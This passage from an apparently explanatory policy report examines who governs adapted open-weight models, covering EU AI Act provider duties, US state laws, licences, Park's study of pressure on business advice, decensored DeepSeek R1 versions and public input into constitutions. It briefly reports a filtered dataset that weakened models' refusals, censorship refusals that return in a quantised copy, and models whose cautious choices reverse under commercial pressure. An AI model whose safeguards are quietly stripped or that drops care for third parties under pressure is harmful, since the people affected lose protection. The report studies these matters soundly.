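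For the lender, the source of the training examples would matter more than their number. Training on a few thousand invented applications with polite refusals to guess the applicant's religion should pass, but training on ten years of the lender's own decisions could fail, even with the same amount of computing, because past discrimination may have influenced those decisions.

The Commission kept the one-third threshold in its final guidelines, mainly so that most companies can adapt a model without taking on a developer's duties. It also expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, in ways the original developer couldn't have foreseen. A relative threshold treats companies with small and large models alike, since training a larger model on the same data requires more computing. The Commission accepts that few modifications cross the threshold now, and expects more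 to do so as companies spend more on training.

Hacker and Holweg are right that the amount of computing used doesn't track risk, but their test has problems too. The company would usually do the review itself, and it would have a reason to find nothing serious. Two careful reviewers could also disagree about what counts as a major risk. And for an ordinary model, becoming the provider mostly brings duties about documentation and copyright. The lender would have to record what it had changed and how it had tested the result, which is useful, but it wouldn't have to restore any refusals that were lost. Only the rules for systemic-risk models require a provider to assess and reduce risks.

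The legal basis for their test is also uncertain. The Act's provision on substantial modifications covers high-risk systems, and Hacker and Holweg extend it to models by analogy. They acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Court also has the final say on the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

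### Changes below the line

Nearly all adapting companies will stay below one third, and the Commission's guidelines don't specify who must then keep the model's documentation up to date. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) concludes that the duty seems to stay with the original developer. That duty is hard to carry out when the developer has published the weights, because the Act doesn't require the lender to tell the developer what it has done, and the developer may not know that the lender exists.

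A commercial licence can deal with this by requiring customers to report their modifications, allow audits and pay any fines they cause. Orrick warns that such terms may be a problem for open models, because a licence that restricts use or modification too much no longer counts as free and open-source under the Act. The developer would then lose its exemption.

It is also unclear whether several small modifications count together toward the threshold. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. With the model in the table, the lender would need about 60 training runs of 200 billion tokens each to reach the threshold. The question therefore matters to companies that continually retrain on large amounts of text, but hardly affects one that updates a few rules.

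Putting a company's own name on the model is riskier. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company should count as the provider if it calls its version of someone else's model "PromptCompany-GPT", because the name invites people to trust the model as the company's own work. An unrelated name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid this. Orrick also sees branding as a likely exception to the developer's continuing responsibility. The Court of Justice has not considered either view, but choosing another name takes little effort.

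Duties to regulators are separate from liability to people the model harms. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model should also count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect even if it was not careless. But the directive mainly addresses injury, property damage and lost data, so an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan would have to rely on discrimination, consumer or data protection law, and would normally bring the claim against the lender.

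### High-risk systems

The one-third rule does not affect whether the lender is the provider of a high-risk system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy. The lender's assistant ranks applicants by their ability to repay, so it almost certainly belongs on that list. The lender is the system's provider because it built the system and put it into service, and it would be the provider even if it had used the downloaded model unchanged.

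Article 25 covers companies that start with a system someone else has built. It makes them the provider in three situations.

| What the company does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system | A bank sells another firm's credit-scoring software under its own brand |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | A bank retrains that software on its own loan files and changes how it ranks people |
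| Gives another system a high-risk purpose | A loan officer uses a general chatbot to rank applicants |

The last situation can arise without any technical work. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT for a first screening of a few job applications. In their view, the department immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check the results by hand.

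A modification is substantial if it wasn't planned for in the system's original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. Those requirements include risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight, accuracy and security. Changing the font on the loan officer's screen wouldn't count. Replacing the base model very likely would, because every test result could change. Retraining the assistant to apply one amended rule, or editing the instructions or the guard model's policy, falls somewhere in between. Changes to a rule that has been moved out of the weights therefore don't count in the one-third calculation, but Article 25 can still apply to them.

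If responsibility moves to a new provider, the company that built the original system must cooperate with that provider and supply the information it needs, unless the original company had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

A Chinese court made a similar distinction between model and system. Sun and colleagues describe how it convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the parts they had added elicited the obscene output.

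### When the EU rules apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | Since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as credit, employment and education | 2 December 2027, formerly 2 August 2026 |
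| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, formerly 2 August 2027 |

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready. Some guidance is also unfinished. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility is divided between companies. Those guidelines should show the lender how to treat a retraining run.

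High-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply do not have to comply until their design changes significantly. A lender that launches its assistant in 2027 might therefore avoid the new duties for years by leaving its design largely unchanged. This gives the lender a reason to delay significant updates, including those prompted by a new law or a better base model.

Two other amendments matter to companies that adapt models. One lets a company process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or religion, to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and the company has proper safeguards. That could let the lender compare its decisions across groups of applicants, which it might not otherwise be able to do. The other bans systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Cooley, the ban applies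 from 2 December 2026. It can cover a provider who never intended such use if the system foreseeably produces this material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight image model should therefore check that the original safeguards still work.

### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of the most powerful models, but none is likely to apply to an ordinary company that adapts a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). The 200-billion-token run on a 32-billion-parameter model falls below that threshold by a factor of about 2,600. The law counts fine-tuning towards the total, but its duties fall on a developer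 that has itself used, or plans to use, that much computing, so downloading a model that someone else trained above the threshold shouldn't trigger them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for these reports. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028.

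A large bank easily exceeds $500 million in revenue, but revenue alone doesn't make it a frontier developer. The laws could still help the bank indirectly, since a published safety framework or audit gives it more information about a base model. However, a developer that does no business in these states may not publish either.

### Approval for changes that haven't happened yet

Most of these rules require someone to assess a change after it is made. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different procedure for medical devices that their makers expect to keep changing. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

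Suppose a company adapts an open-weight model to find signs of a stroke in brain scans and wants to retrain it every few months. The plan has three parts:

1. **The changes.** The company lists the specific modifications it intends to make, such as retraining on scans from new types of scanner.
2. **The protocol.** It sets out how it will collect the data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. The protocol might require the new version to find at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of scans and to do no worse than the old version for any age group.
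3. **The impact assessment.** It explains the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination, and how the protocol controls those risks.

If the FDA authorises the device with this plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A version that finds only 90% of strokes fails, so the company can't release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it needs new authorisation, because that is a new use.

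The method works best when a company can predict what it will change and measure the result with a number, as with new scanners. New laws are often harder to plan for, because nobody can write the test before the legislature has written the rule. But the lender could plan for some changes, such as a new list of required documents or a yearly update of the base model, and decide in advance which tests the new version must pass.

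Under the AI Act, a change counts as substantial only if the original assessment didn't plan for it, so the lender can describe its expected updates in that assessment, along with the tests it will run and the results it will accept. For credit systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so unlike with the FDA, no regulator approves the plan beforehand. This is faster, but the lender can't be sure its regulator will later agree that a particular update was within the plan.

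US bank supervisors have traditionally relied on internal controls rather than advance approval. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency established this approach in 2011 with guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, document how each one works and its limits, monitor results, and have people who didn't build a model test it. Banks were to validate new models and material changes to existing ones, including models bought from others.

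For the lender's assistant, this would mean that the team that writes the training examples doesn't also decide whether the new version is good enough. SR 11-7 dates from a time when bank models mostly produced numbers, such as the probability that a borrower would default, and models that produce text are harder to validate. Supervisors may treat generative AI separately in later guidance, so the lender should confirm which document currently covers its assistant. Even if no rule specifically requires it, independent testing is sensible for a model whose behaviour can vary between two identical training runs.

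### Licences and acceptable use policies

The developer can also use private rules to try to control what others do with its model. A licence grants permission to copy, use and modify the weights. An acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses, such as fraud or unlawful discrimination, but many developers publish only a licence.

Chae and colleagues examined the model cards of the 500 open-weight models that were most downloaded as of 11 January 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing such models. A model card is the page on which a developer describes its model.

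| What Chae and colleagues found | Share of the 500 models (%) |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6 |
| An explicit licence | 85.0 |
| Safety-specific information in the card | 75.2 |
| A permissive open-source licence | 61.4 |
| An acceptable use policy | 21.2 |

The share of models with a usage policy depends on which policies are counted. Alibaba has published one for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Including it would raise the share to about 40%. Leaving it out seems reasonable for their purpose, since a company that downloads Qwen and reads everything that comes with it could still miss the policy.

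More popular models didn't have better documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety-related language the cards contained, while the developer mattered a good deal. Meta and Google, for example, tended to write more about safety than Alibaba did. Many cards contained only general warnings that a model might produce harmful content, without describing tests or known failures. Developers also seldom disclosed in the cards whether a model was trained on another model's output, so the lender often can't tell where its base model's refusal behavior came from.

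Even a published policy may not bind the lender, for several reasons.

An open-source licence works as a one-sided grant of permission, so nobody has to sign it, but a list of extra restrictions generally needs some form of consent. US courts have often declined to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless the user knew about them or should have noticed them. Downloading a file from a page that doesn't mention the restrictions is weak evidence of consent.

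If a developer releases a model under a permissive licence but forbids some uses in a separate document, a licensee can argue that the licence prevails. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow use for any purpose, and the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source excludes licences that restrict use in particular fields.

These licences depend on the developer owning a copyright. Copyright normally requires a human author, but a training program calculates the weights. No court has settled whether weights qualify for copyright. If they don't, someone who breaks the terms of a licence may not be infringing copyright.

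**Detection.** A developer will rarely learn that someone with a downloaded copy has broken its policy.

A developer has a better chance of enforcing its restrictions if it writes them into the licence, as Meta does for Llama. Of the 500 models, 17.8% had a custom licence of this kind. A drawback in the EU is that such a licence may not count as free and open-source. The Commission excludes licences that limit commercial use or require special permission above a certain number of users, but it accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. It would probably accept a narrow ban on helping to build weapons, but might not accept a long list of disapproved uses.

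Chae and colleagues recommend licences written for open-weight models, a standard form for acceptable use policies and a safety card that records where a model came from and how its developer tested it. These documents would make the rules and a model's weaknesses clearer to companies, but a developer would still have trouble finding out who had ignored the rules.

Post-training platforms are in a stronger position because the lender accepts their terms when it opens an account, and they can stop its training jobs or suspend the account. If those terms forbid unlawful profiling, they bind the lender even when the base model's policy doesn't.

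If the assistant turns out to discriminate, the lender probably can't recover its losses from whoever released the weights, because the Apache 2.0 and MIT licenses disclaim warranties and exclude most of the developer's liability. The lender could ask a platform or a consultancy to accept part of that risk in a paid contract.

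## Who decides how an adapted model should behave?

The law settles some of the lender's choices, such as whether it may discriminate by national origin, but it leaves many others open. For example, the assistant might suggest a cheaper loan than the one an applicant asked for, or say nothing. It might explain payslip forgery to all staff, to the fraud team only, or to nobody. The developer, the post-training platform, the lender, the legislature, the banking profession and the applicants all have some claim to decide such questions. The lender can't avoid these questions by leaving the model as it is, because the developer's training already favours some answers over others.

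### The values in an unmodified model

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) tests how far a model's business advice depends on its post-training. Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, wrote 20 scenarios, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, a food factory finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. It can keep producing while it monitors the problem, or stop until it finds the source. The scenarios cover physical safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, autonomy and the welfare of third parties.

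Park tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, along with small commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model answered every scenario 50 times with neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and strong competition.

| | Llama before post-training | Llama after | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
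| Scenarios where the model leaned towards caution | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Cautious answers in those scenarios, neutral wording (%) | 58 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Cautious answers in those scenarios, under pressure (%) | 43 | 82 | 74 | 98 |
| Cases where pressure reversed the model's choice (%) | 67 | 9 | 25 | 2 |

Park describes the advice a company can get from a model as a feasible set, meaning all the patterns of answers within a certain distance of the model's usual ones. A company can move around inside the set by changing its instructions, but it can't enlarge the set without access to the weights. If a model gives the cautious answer with probability $p_0$, the smallest shift that could reverse its choice, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

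$$\kappa_{\text{rev}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left[4p_0(1-p_0)\right]$$

The required shift is 0.51 when $p_0$ is 0.9 and 1.61 when it is 0.99, so a strong habit is much harder to reverse than a moderate one. The post-trained Llama fits this pattern. Pressure reversed its habit in two of the four scenarios where the required shift was below 0.3, but in none of the nine where it was above 1.

The reversal rates exaggerate the difference between the models because they depend on where each model started. Pressure moved the original Llama by only 15 points, but that took it past 50%. Pressure moved GPT-5 mini by 26 points but reversed far fewer of its choices. A small model that chooses each option about half the time may also be guessing, which would make it easy to sway but not usefully flexible. The study's evidence that post-training changes a model's usual advice is stronger than its evidence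 that post-training makes the model rigid.

Some rigidity is also desirable. None of the three post-trained models reversed a choice about physical safety or honesty, and few people would want a model to keep a contaminated production line running because of a financial crisis. The models differed most on the welfare of third parties, where pressure reversed 78% of GPT-5 mini's choices, 33% of the post-trained Llama's and 11% of Claude's. A company's choice of base model therefore also determines which of these trade-offs it can easily adjust.

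In a second experiment, both versions of Llama ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability by priority for eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Each version made 400 rankings. Before post-training, Llama put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8%. After post-training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42%.

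Post-training hardly made the rankings more balanced. On a measure where 0 means equal weight for all five groups and 0.4 means the same ranking every time, the score went from 0.316 to 0.300. The model still ranked some groups above others, but the groups it favoured changed. A lender that asks such a model whether to give struggling borrowers more time might get advice that favours the customer, even though nobody at the lender chose that. The evidence comes from one small model and deliberately generic decisions, so other models may favour other groups.

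### DeepSeek R1 and its American versions

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model. Users soon noticed that R1 refused questions about subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, or answered them with the Chinese government's position. Promptfoo, which makes AI testing software, tested R1 on 1,360 politically sensitive prompts, and it refused about 85% of them.

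China's interim rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard that quantifies part of this requirement, a service should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. DeepSeek's own app had an additional filter, but part of the behaviour was in the weights, so people who downloaded the model got it too.

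Two American companies then post-trained versions that answer such questions.

| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Company and date | Perplexity, February 2025 | Microsoft, April 2025 |
| Target behaviour | Direct answers on about 300 topics that Perplexity's experts considered censored | Answers on blocked topics, and fewer harmful answers |
| Test | More than 1,000 prompts in several languages, judged by people and language models | About 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, plus a public test of harmful requests |
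| Reported result | Few evasive answers, with mathematics and reasoning about as good as before | Answers to 99.3% of the prompts, 2.2 times as many as R1, and less harmful content than R1 or R1 1776 |

Perplexity, an AI search company, gave the example of a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1's answer gave Beijing's position on Taiwan, while R1 1776's answer discussed chip supply and the risk of conflict. Microsoft combined the removal of political restrictions with training on 110,000 safety examples. Its results suggest that a company can remove these restrictions and strengthen a model's refusals of harmful requests at the same time.

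Some critics thought that Perplexity had replaced one national viewpoint with another, and pointed to the name R1 1776, which refers to the year of American independence. Others doubted that the restrictions had gone. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched a 70-billion-parameter version of the model for subjects it would not discuss. The full-precision model showed little sign of this censorship, but refusals that matched Chinese policy returned in a quantised copy. Thomas Cao, who studies technology policy at Tufts University, discussed a similar project by another company with MIT Technology Review in November 2025. He said that Chinese censorship affects every stage of a model's training, so answers to a small set of questions can't show that a company has removed it.

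The tests also leave the first objection largely unanswered. A high response rate shows that the model says something about Taiwan, but not that it describes the dispute fairly. Both companies chose topics that China restricts, so their tests would not reveal a new slant on subjects that are sensitive in the United States. A better test would include contested questions from several countries, with judges who disagree about the answers.

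Neither company needed permission from DeepSeek or the Chinese government, because the licence allowed the changes and the Chinese rules don't govern a service offered only abroad. The same licence would let a company in China train R1 to follow those rules more closely. Whoever trains an open-weight model next decides how it behaves, so open weights don't favour either political outcome.

### What developers keep for themselves

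The best argument for letting developers decide is that they know the model and can test it for dangers a lender would never think of. A fault in the developer's training can also spread to thousands of products. But developers have commercial interests and no public mandate, and they can't foresee what every company will need, such as the fraud team's need for answers about forged payslips. Developers can reply that they need to set only the outer limits and can leave the rest to others.

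OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, divides authority among OpenAI, businesses and users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets firm boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Businesses that build products on the models direct those products within the boundaries, and users direct the work within what the businesses allow. An updated chain of command determines which instruction applies when instructions conflict. The October 2026 edition also removed most of the detailed style rules, and the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer.

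This arrangement leaves the businesses and users considerable choice. For example, they can ask for a particular perspective on a question, but the model should otherwise stay objective. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the chain of command partly as a way to avoid having the model decide moral questions. The boundaries still reflect OpenAI's own moral judgements. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* based its red lines on human safety and human rights.

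In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft AI, objects to *Claude's Constitution*, which its rival Anthropic calls the "final authority" on its vision for its model Claude. Suleyman argues that the document trains Claude to believe it may be conscious, which could make such a system harder to control. He calls for collective norms on how companies write and use these documents. His objection shows that developers disagree about what belongs in the outer limits.

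In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The 37-page document should guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft also requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

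A developer has far less power over these matters once it has published a model's weights.

| What the developer wants to control | On its own servers | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Firm safety boundaries | It can train the model, filter requests and close accounts | Its training remains until someone changes it |
| Whose instructions come first | It can place its own instructions above the customer's | The company running the model writes all the instructions |
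| Shutdown | It can stop the model | Only whoever controls the machine can stop it |
| Later editions of its rules | It can update or retire a model | The copy stays as it was |

This limit applies to OpenAI's own gpt-oss models, whose weights it publishes. A company that downloads one can train it to follow a different chain of command, and a licence does little to prevent this if OpenAI never finds out. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out a different gap in Microsoft's code, which binds the company's own models but not the ones it hosts for others. A lender that runs a Llama or Qwen model on Microsoft's cloud therefore has no assurance from the code about how that model will behave.

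Even full control of the weights doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. OpenAI tested how often its models follow its Model Spec and found rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The rules can also leave hard cases open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach readers or models what to do in difficult cases.

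These documents still matter for adapted models because most companies change only a few behaviours and keep the developer's choices for everything else. A published document at least tells them what the developer intended. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses an earlier edition of the Model Spec, firmly rejects the idea that capable open models make the Spec irrelevant.

### What a platform can refuse

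After an open-weight model is released, its developer can no longer refuse work on it, but a post-training platform still can. The platform also handles jobs from many customers, so it may recognise a pattern of abuse that no single customer would.

A cloud provider can turn away a customer, leave a model out of its catalogue, reject a training file, or decline to run the finished model. Microsoft says it manages the training environments and hosting on its cloud platforms, which gives it access to each of these stages. When customers fine-tune OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud service, Microsoft screens the training data for harmful content and tests the finished model. Failing either check can stop the model from going into use.

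Such checks work best against openly harmful data. In the *Safety Offset Learning* experiments, a content filter passed all 1,000 examples in a dataset that later weakened three models' refusals. Testing the finished model is therefore more informative than scanning the file. But the platform can't tell a deliberate change from damage unless it knows what the model is for.

Giving platforms more say would worry customers with unpopular but lawful purposes. A few cloud companies could end up deciding what others may build, with little explanation and no right of appeal. Platforms can answer that they publish their terms and that customers can go elsewhere. That answer is fair to an ordinary lender, but it weakens the platform's case for acting as a safeguard, because a determined customer can also move an open-weight model to another platform or run it on its own processors. A refusal therefore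 makes a harmful project harder but does not end it.

Platforms may also adapt models before offering them. At a US Senate hearing in May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had been able to change the DeepSeek model to remove harmful effects. Customers who pick a model from a catalogue should therefore ask whether and how the platform has altered it.

### The case for the adapting company

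The lender has the most direct practical claim to deciding how the model should behave. It answers to regulators for its lending decisions, knows its staff's daily work, and will hear from applicants when something goes wrong. AI21 Labs' *AI Code of Conduct* compares training a model in a company's values to training new employees. AI21, which sells language models, uses software to check a large number of outputs, and people then evaluate a selection.

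The comparison with employees also shows what is wrong with leaving every decision to the company. The lender might train its assistant to recommend the most profitable loan an applicant will accept. A human adviser could object, resign or go to the regulator, but a model trained to recommend that loan will normally do so in every branch at once. Defenders of company control can reply that consumer law covers many such cases, and that a written policy leaves better evidence than a sales manager's spoken hints, though that evidence helps an applicant only if somebody has a right to see it.

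A company may also make its choices without noticing. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) lists decisions that help determine a model's values: who labels the examples, what guidelines they follow, how the company settles disagreements, and which benchmarks it uses. If the lender lets its sales team write all the preferred answers, the assistant will learn the sales team's view of a good loan, even if the board has approved a different one. Asking staff from sales, compliance and debt advice to label the same cases would show where they disagree.

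Park suspects that when departments disagree about safety or fairness, companies may sometimes prefer to avoid the argument by handing the decision to a model, which makes a matter for negotiation look like a technical result. Park doesn't test this. A lender that trains its own assistant would find it harder to blame the vendor for the result, since the lender approved the training examples.

### Governments as lawmakers and as customers

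A legislature can settle questions that companies would otherwise answer in their own interest, and its rules apply to every lender. In a democracy, voters can remove the legislators who wrote those rules. A democratic legislature therefore has the strongest claim to decide when a choice affects people's rights. But a government may use the same power to protect itself, as China's rules on political speech show. Elections, courts and open debate offer some protection where they work well. Where they don't, people still have some protection because a law applies only within a limited territory. Perplexity, for example, could publish its version of R1 because it was outside China.

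Laws also leave gaps, because legislators can't specify how a model should respond in every conversation. Some regulators put the burden on the developer. According to *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026), Australia's medical products regulator has told developers of general-purpose models that they must either prevent people from using their products for health support or show that the products are safe for it.

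The US government has also used its position as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
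- **Ideological neutrality.** The model should be a nonpartisan tool. Its developer should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into procurement rules in December 2025, in memorandum M-26-04. The memorandum gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and contracts for language models must now include the two principles. Agencies must ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, documentation such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They can also ask for more detail about training, the results of bias tests, and changes made by a company other than the developer. A supplier that sells an adapted open-weight model should therefore expect questions about its own training as well as the original model's.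 If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke the principles and didn't correct the problem, the supplier may have to pay for taking the model out of service.

Critics say the order is itself ideological, since its text names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. Defenders answer that any customer may specify what it buys, and that private companies remain free to buy something else. The rules are milder than the order's title suggests, because a supplier can do much of what they require by disclosing its instructions, policies and test results, without proving that every answer is neutral. Neutrality would be hard to prove, since neither version of Llama in Park's experiment treated the five groups equally, and a developer could produce either pattern unintentionally.

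Adaptation makes it easier to apply a government's preferences only to the model that government uses. A supplier with open weights can train a separate adapter for federal agencies without changing the version its other customers use. A developer with a single hosted model may find it cheaper to apply one government's standard to everyone.

### Professions and their codes

Professions have spent decades working out how their members should treat people, and their codes are more specific than most AI companies' principles. Williams and colleagues make this argument about mental health. A general instruction to be helpful leaves out things therapists learn in training, such as sometimes withholding reassurance, because it can reinforce a patient's avoidance of what they fear, and challenging a distorted belief gently instead of agreeing with it.

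Williams and colleagues propose a clinical constitution for AI that the health professions would help write. Developers would use it to train models, and supervisors would use it as a standard for detecting problems that build up over weeks, such as a user's growing dependence. Writing the values down also lets clinicians, regulators and patients object to them.

A profession can be wrong, though, and may protect its members' status and income. Therapists also disagree about treatment, and patients from different cultures may want different things. Williams and colleagues respond that the constitution should allow a range of defensible approaches and draw on discussions with people who have lived with mental illness. Training may still distort the constitution. If another language model judges which answers follow it, the trained model learns that judge's interpretation, including any tendency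 to please the user.

Lending is a harder case than therapy because loan officers usually don't belong to a profession with the authority of medicine. A lender could still adopt standards from related fields, such as debt counselling or accounting. Thomson Reuters did something similar when it included journalistic objectivity in the constitution for its models.

### The people affected

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that individuals and communities should be able to decide what goals an AI system pursues on their behalf. They want AI to support human flourishing, but warn that this becomes paternalism if a developer defines a good life and nudges everyone towards it. Each person should choose whether their system just follows instructions or holds them to their own longer-term goals. They favour many centres of oversight over a single authority.

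Giving users control works well when they are the people affected. The lender's assistant takes instructions from a loan officer but affects an applicant who never sees it, so giving the officer more control would give the applicant less. Applicants also can't negotiate individually over how one shared assistant ranks them all, so any say they have must be collective.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) tested one way to do this. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI system should follow. The participants voted on short statements and could add their own, using Polis, an online tool for group discussion. They cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. Polis then grouped people who had voted alike and scored each statement by how well it did in every group:

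$$\text{consensus} = \prod_g \frac{A_g + 1}{N_g + 2}$$

$A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed, and $N_g$ is the number who voted. With two groups of 100 voters, a statement that 90 people support in one group and 30 in the other scores 0.27, while a statement that 60 people support in each group scores 0.36. Both statements have 120 supporters, but the second scores higher because its support is spread evenly across the groups.

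The researchers turned the most widely accepted statements into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared it with a model trained on a constitution written by Anthropic. The two constitutions overlapped by about half, and the public one emphasised objectivity and accessibility more. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability. The experiment shows that public input can shape a working model without an obvious loss of ability, but not that the model's behaviour would satisfy the people who voted.

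The researchers still made many of the decisions. They chose whom to invite, supplied the opening statements, removed some that participants had added, and rewrote the winning statements so that a model could train on them. The scoring method can also overlook small groups, which matters for lending. If recent immigrants make up 3% of the sample, Polis may never identify them as a separate group, and a statement that harms them could still score well. The lender should therefore not put its ban on profiling to such a vote. Public input suits choices that reasonable people disagree about and that don't affect anyone's rights, such as how bluntly the assistant should word a rejection.

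Developers have since asked for the public's views in other ways. OpenAI's collective alignment project surveyed about 1,000 people in 2025, compared their judgements with the Model Spec and changed some of the Spec's text. Microsoft opened its draft code to public consultation. In both cases the company decided which suggestions to accept.

No company appears to have published an example of using a method like Collective Constitutional AI for an adapted open-weight model. Thomson Reuters published its constitution but wrote it itself. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since a lender could ask a few hundred past applicants to judge 50 disputed answers for far less than it spends on staff to write and test its training examples. The lender would have to include applicants it had turned down, who have the most reason to object and are the hardest to recruit.

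## How should a model keep up with changing ethical standards?

The lender's policy sets out how its assistant should behave today, but the standards behind the policy will change. A new law has a text and a date, but members of a profession may change how they work years before anyone rewrites their code of conduct, and shifts in public norms have no official text.

### A law, a code and a norm

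For almost fifty years, the regulation that implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covered disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without a legitimate reason. For example, ranking applicants by length of residence might disadvantage recent immigrants. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, removed disparate impact from it on 22 April 2026, and the change took effect on 21 July. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) explains that the Act's text doesn't mention effects, and that earlier regulators had relied on congressional reports instead.

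The lender still must not treat applicants differently because of their national origin, so its ban on guessing national origin stays. If it offers mortgages, it can also still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. For its other loans, the new rule removes a federal duty without requiring the lender to change anything.

EU member states, including France, had to apply a new consumer credit directive from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). The directive gives applicants a right to human intervention when a credit check involves automated processing, as the European Parliament's summary explains. The French branches therefore need a way to pass an applicant's file from the assistant to a person.

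Suppose the lender has adopted the professional code of an association of debt advisers, and a new edition requires members to mention a cheaper loan whenever one exists. The new edition has a date, but no law makes the lender follow it, and many advisers may have mentioned cheaper loans for years.

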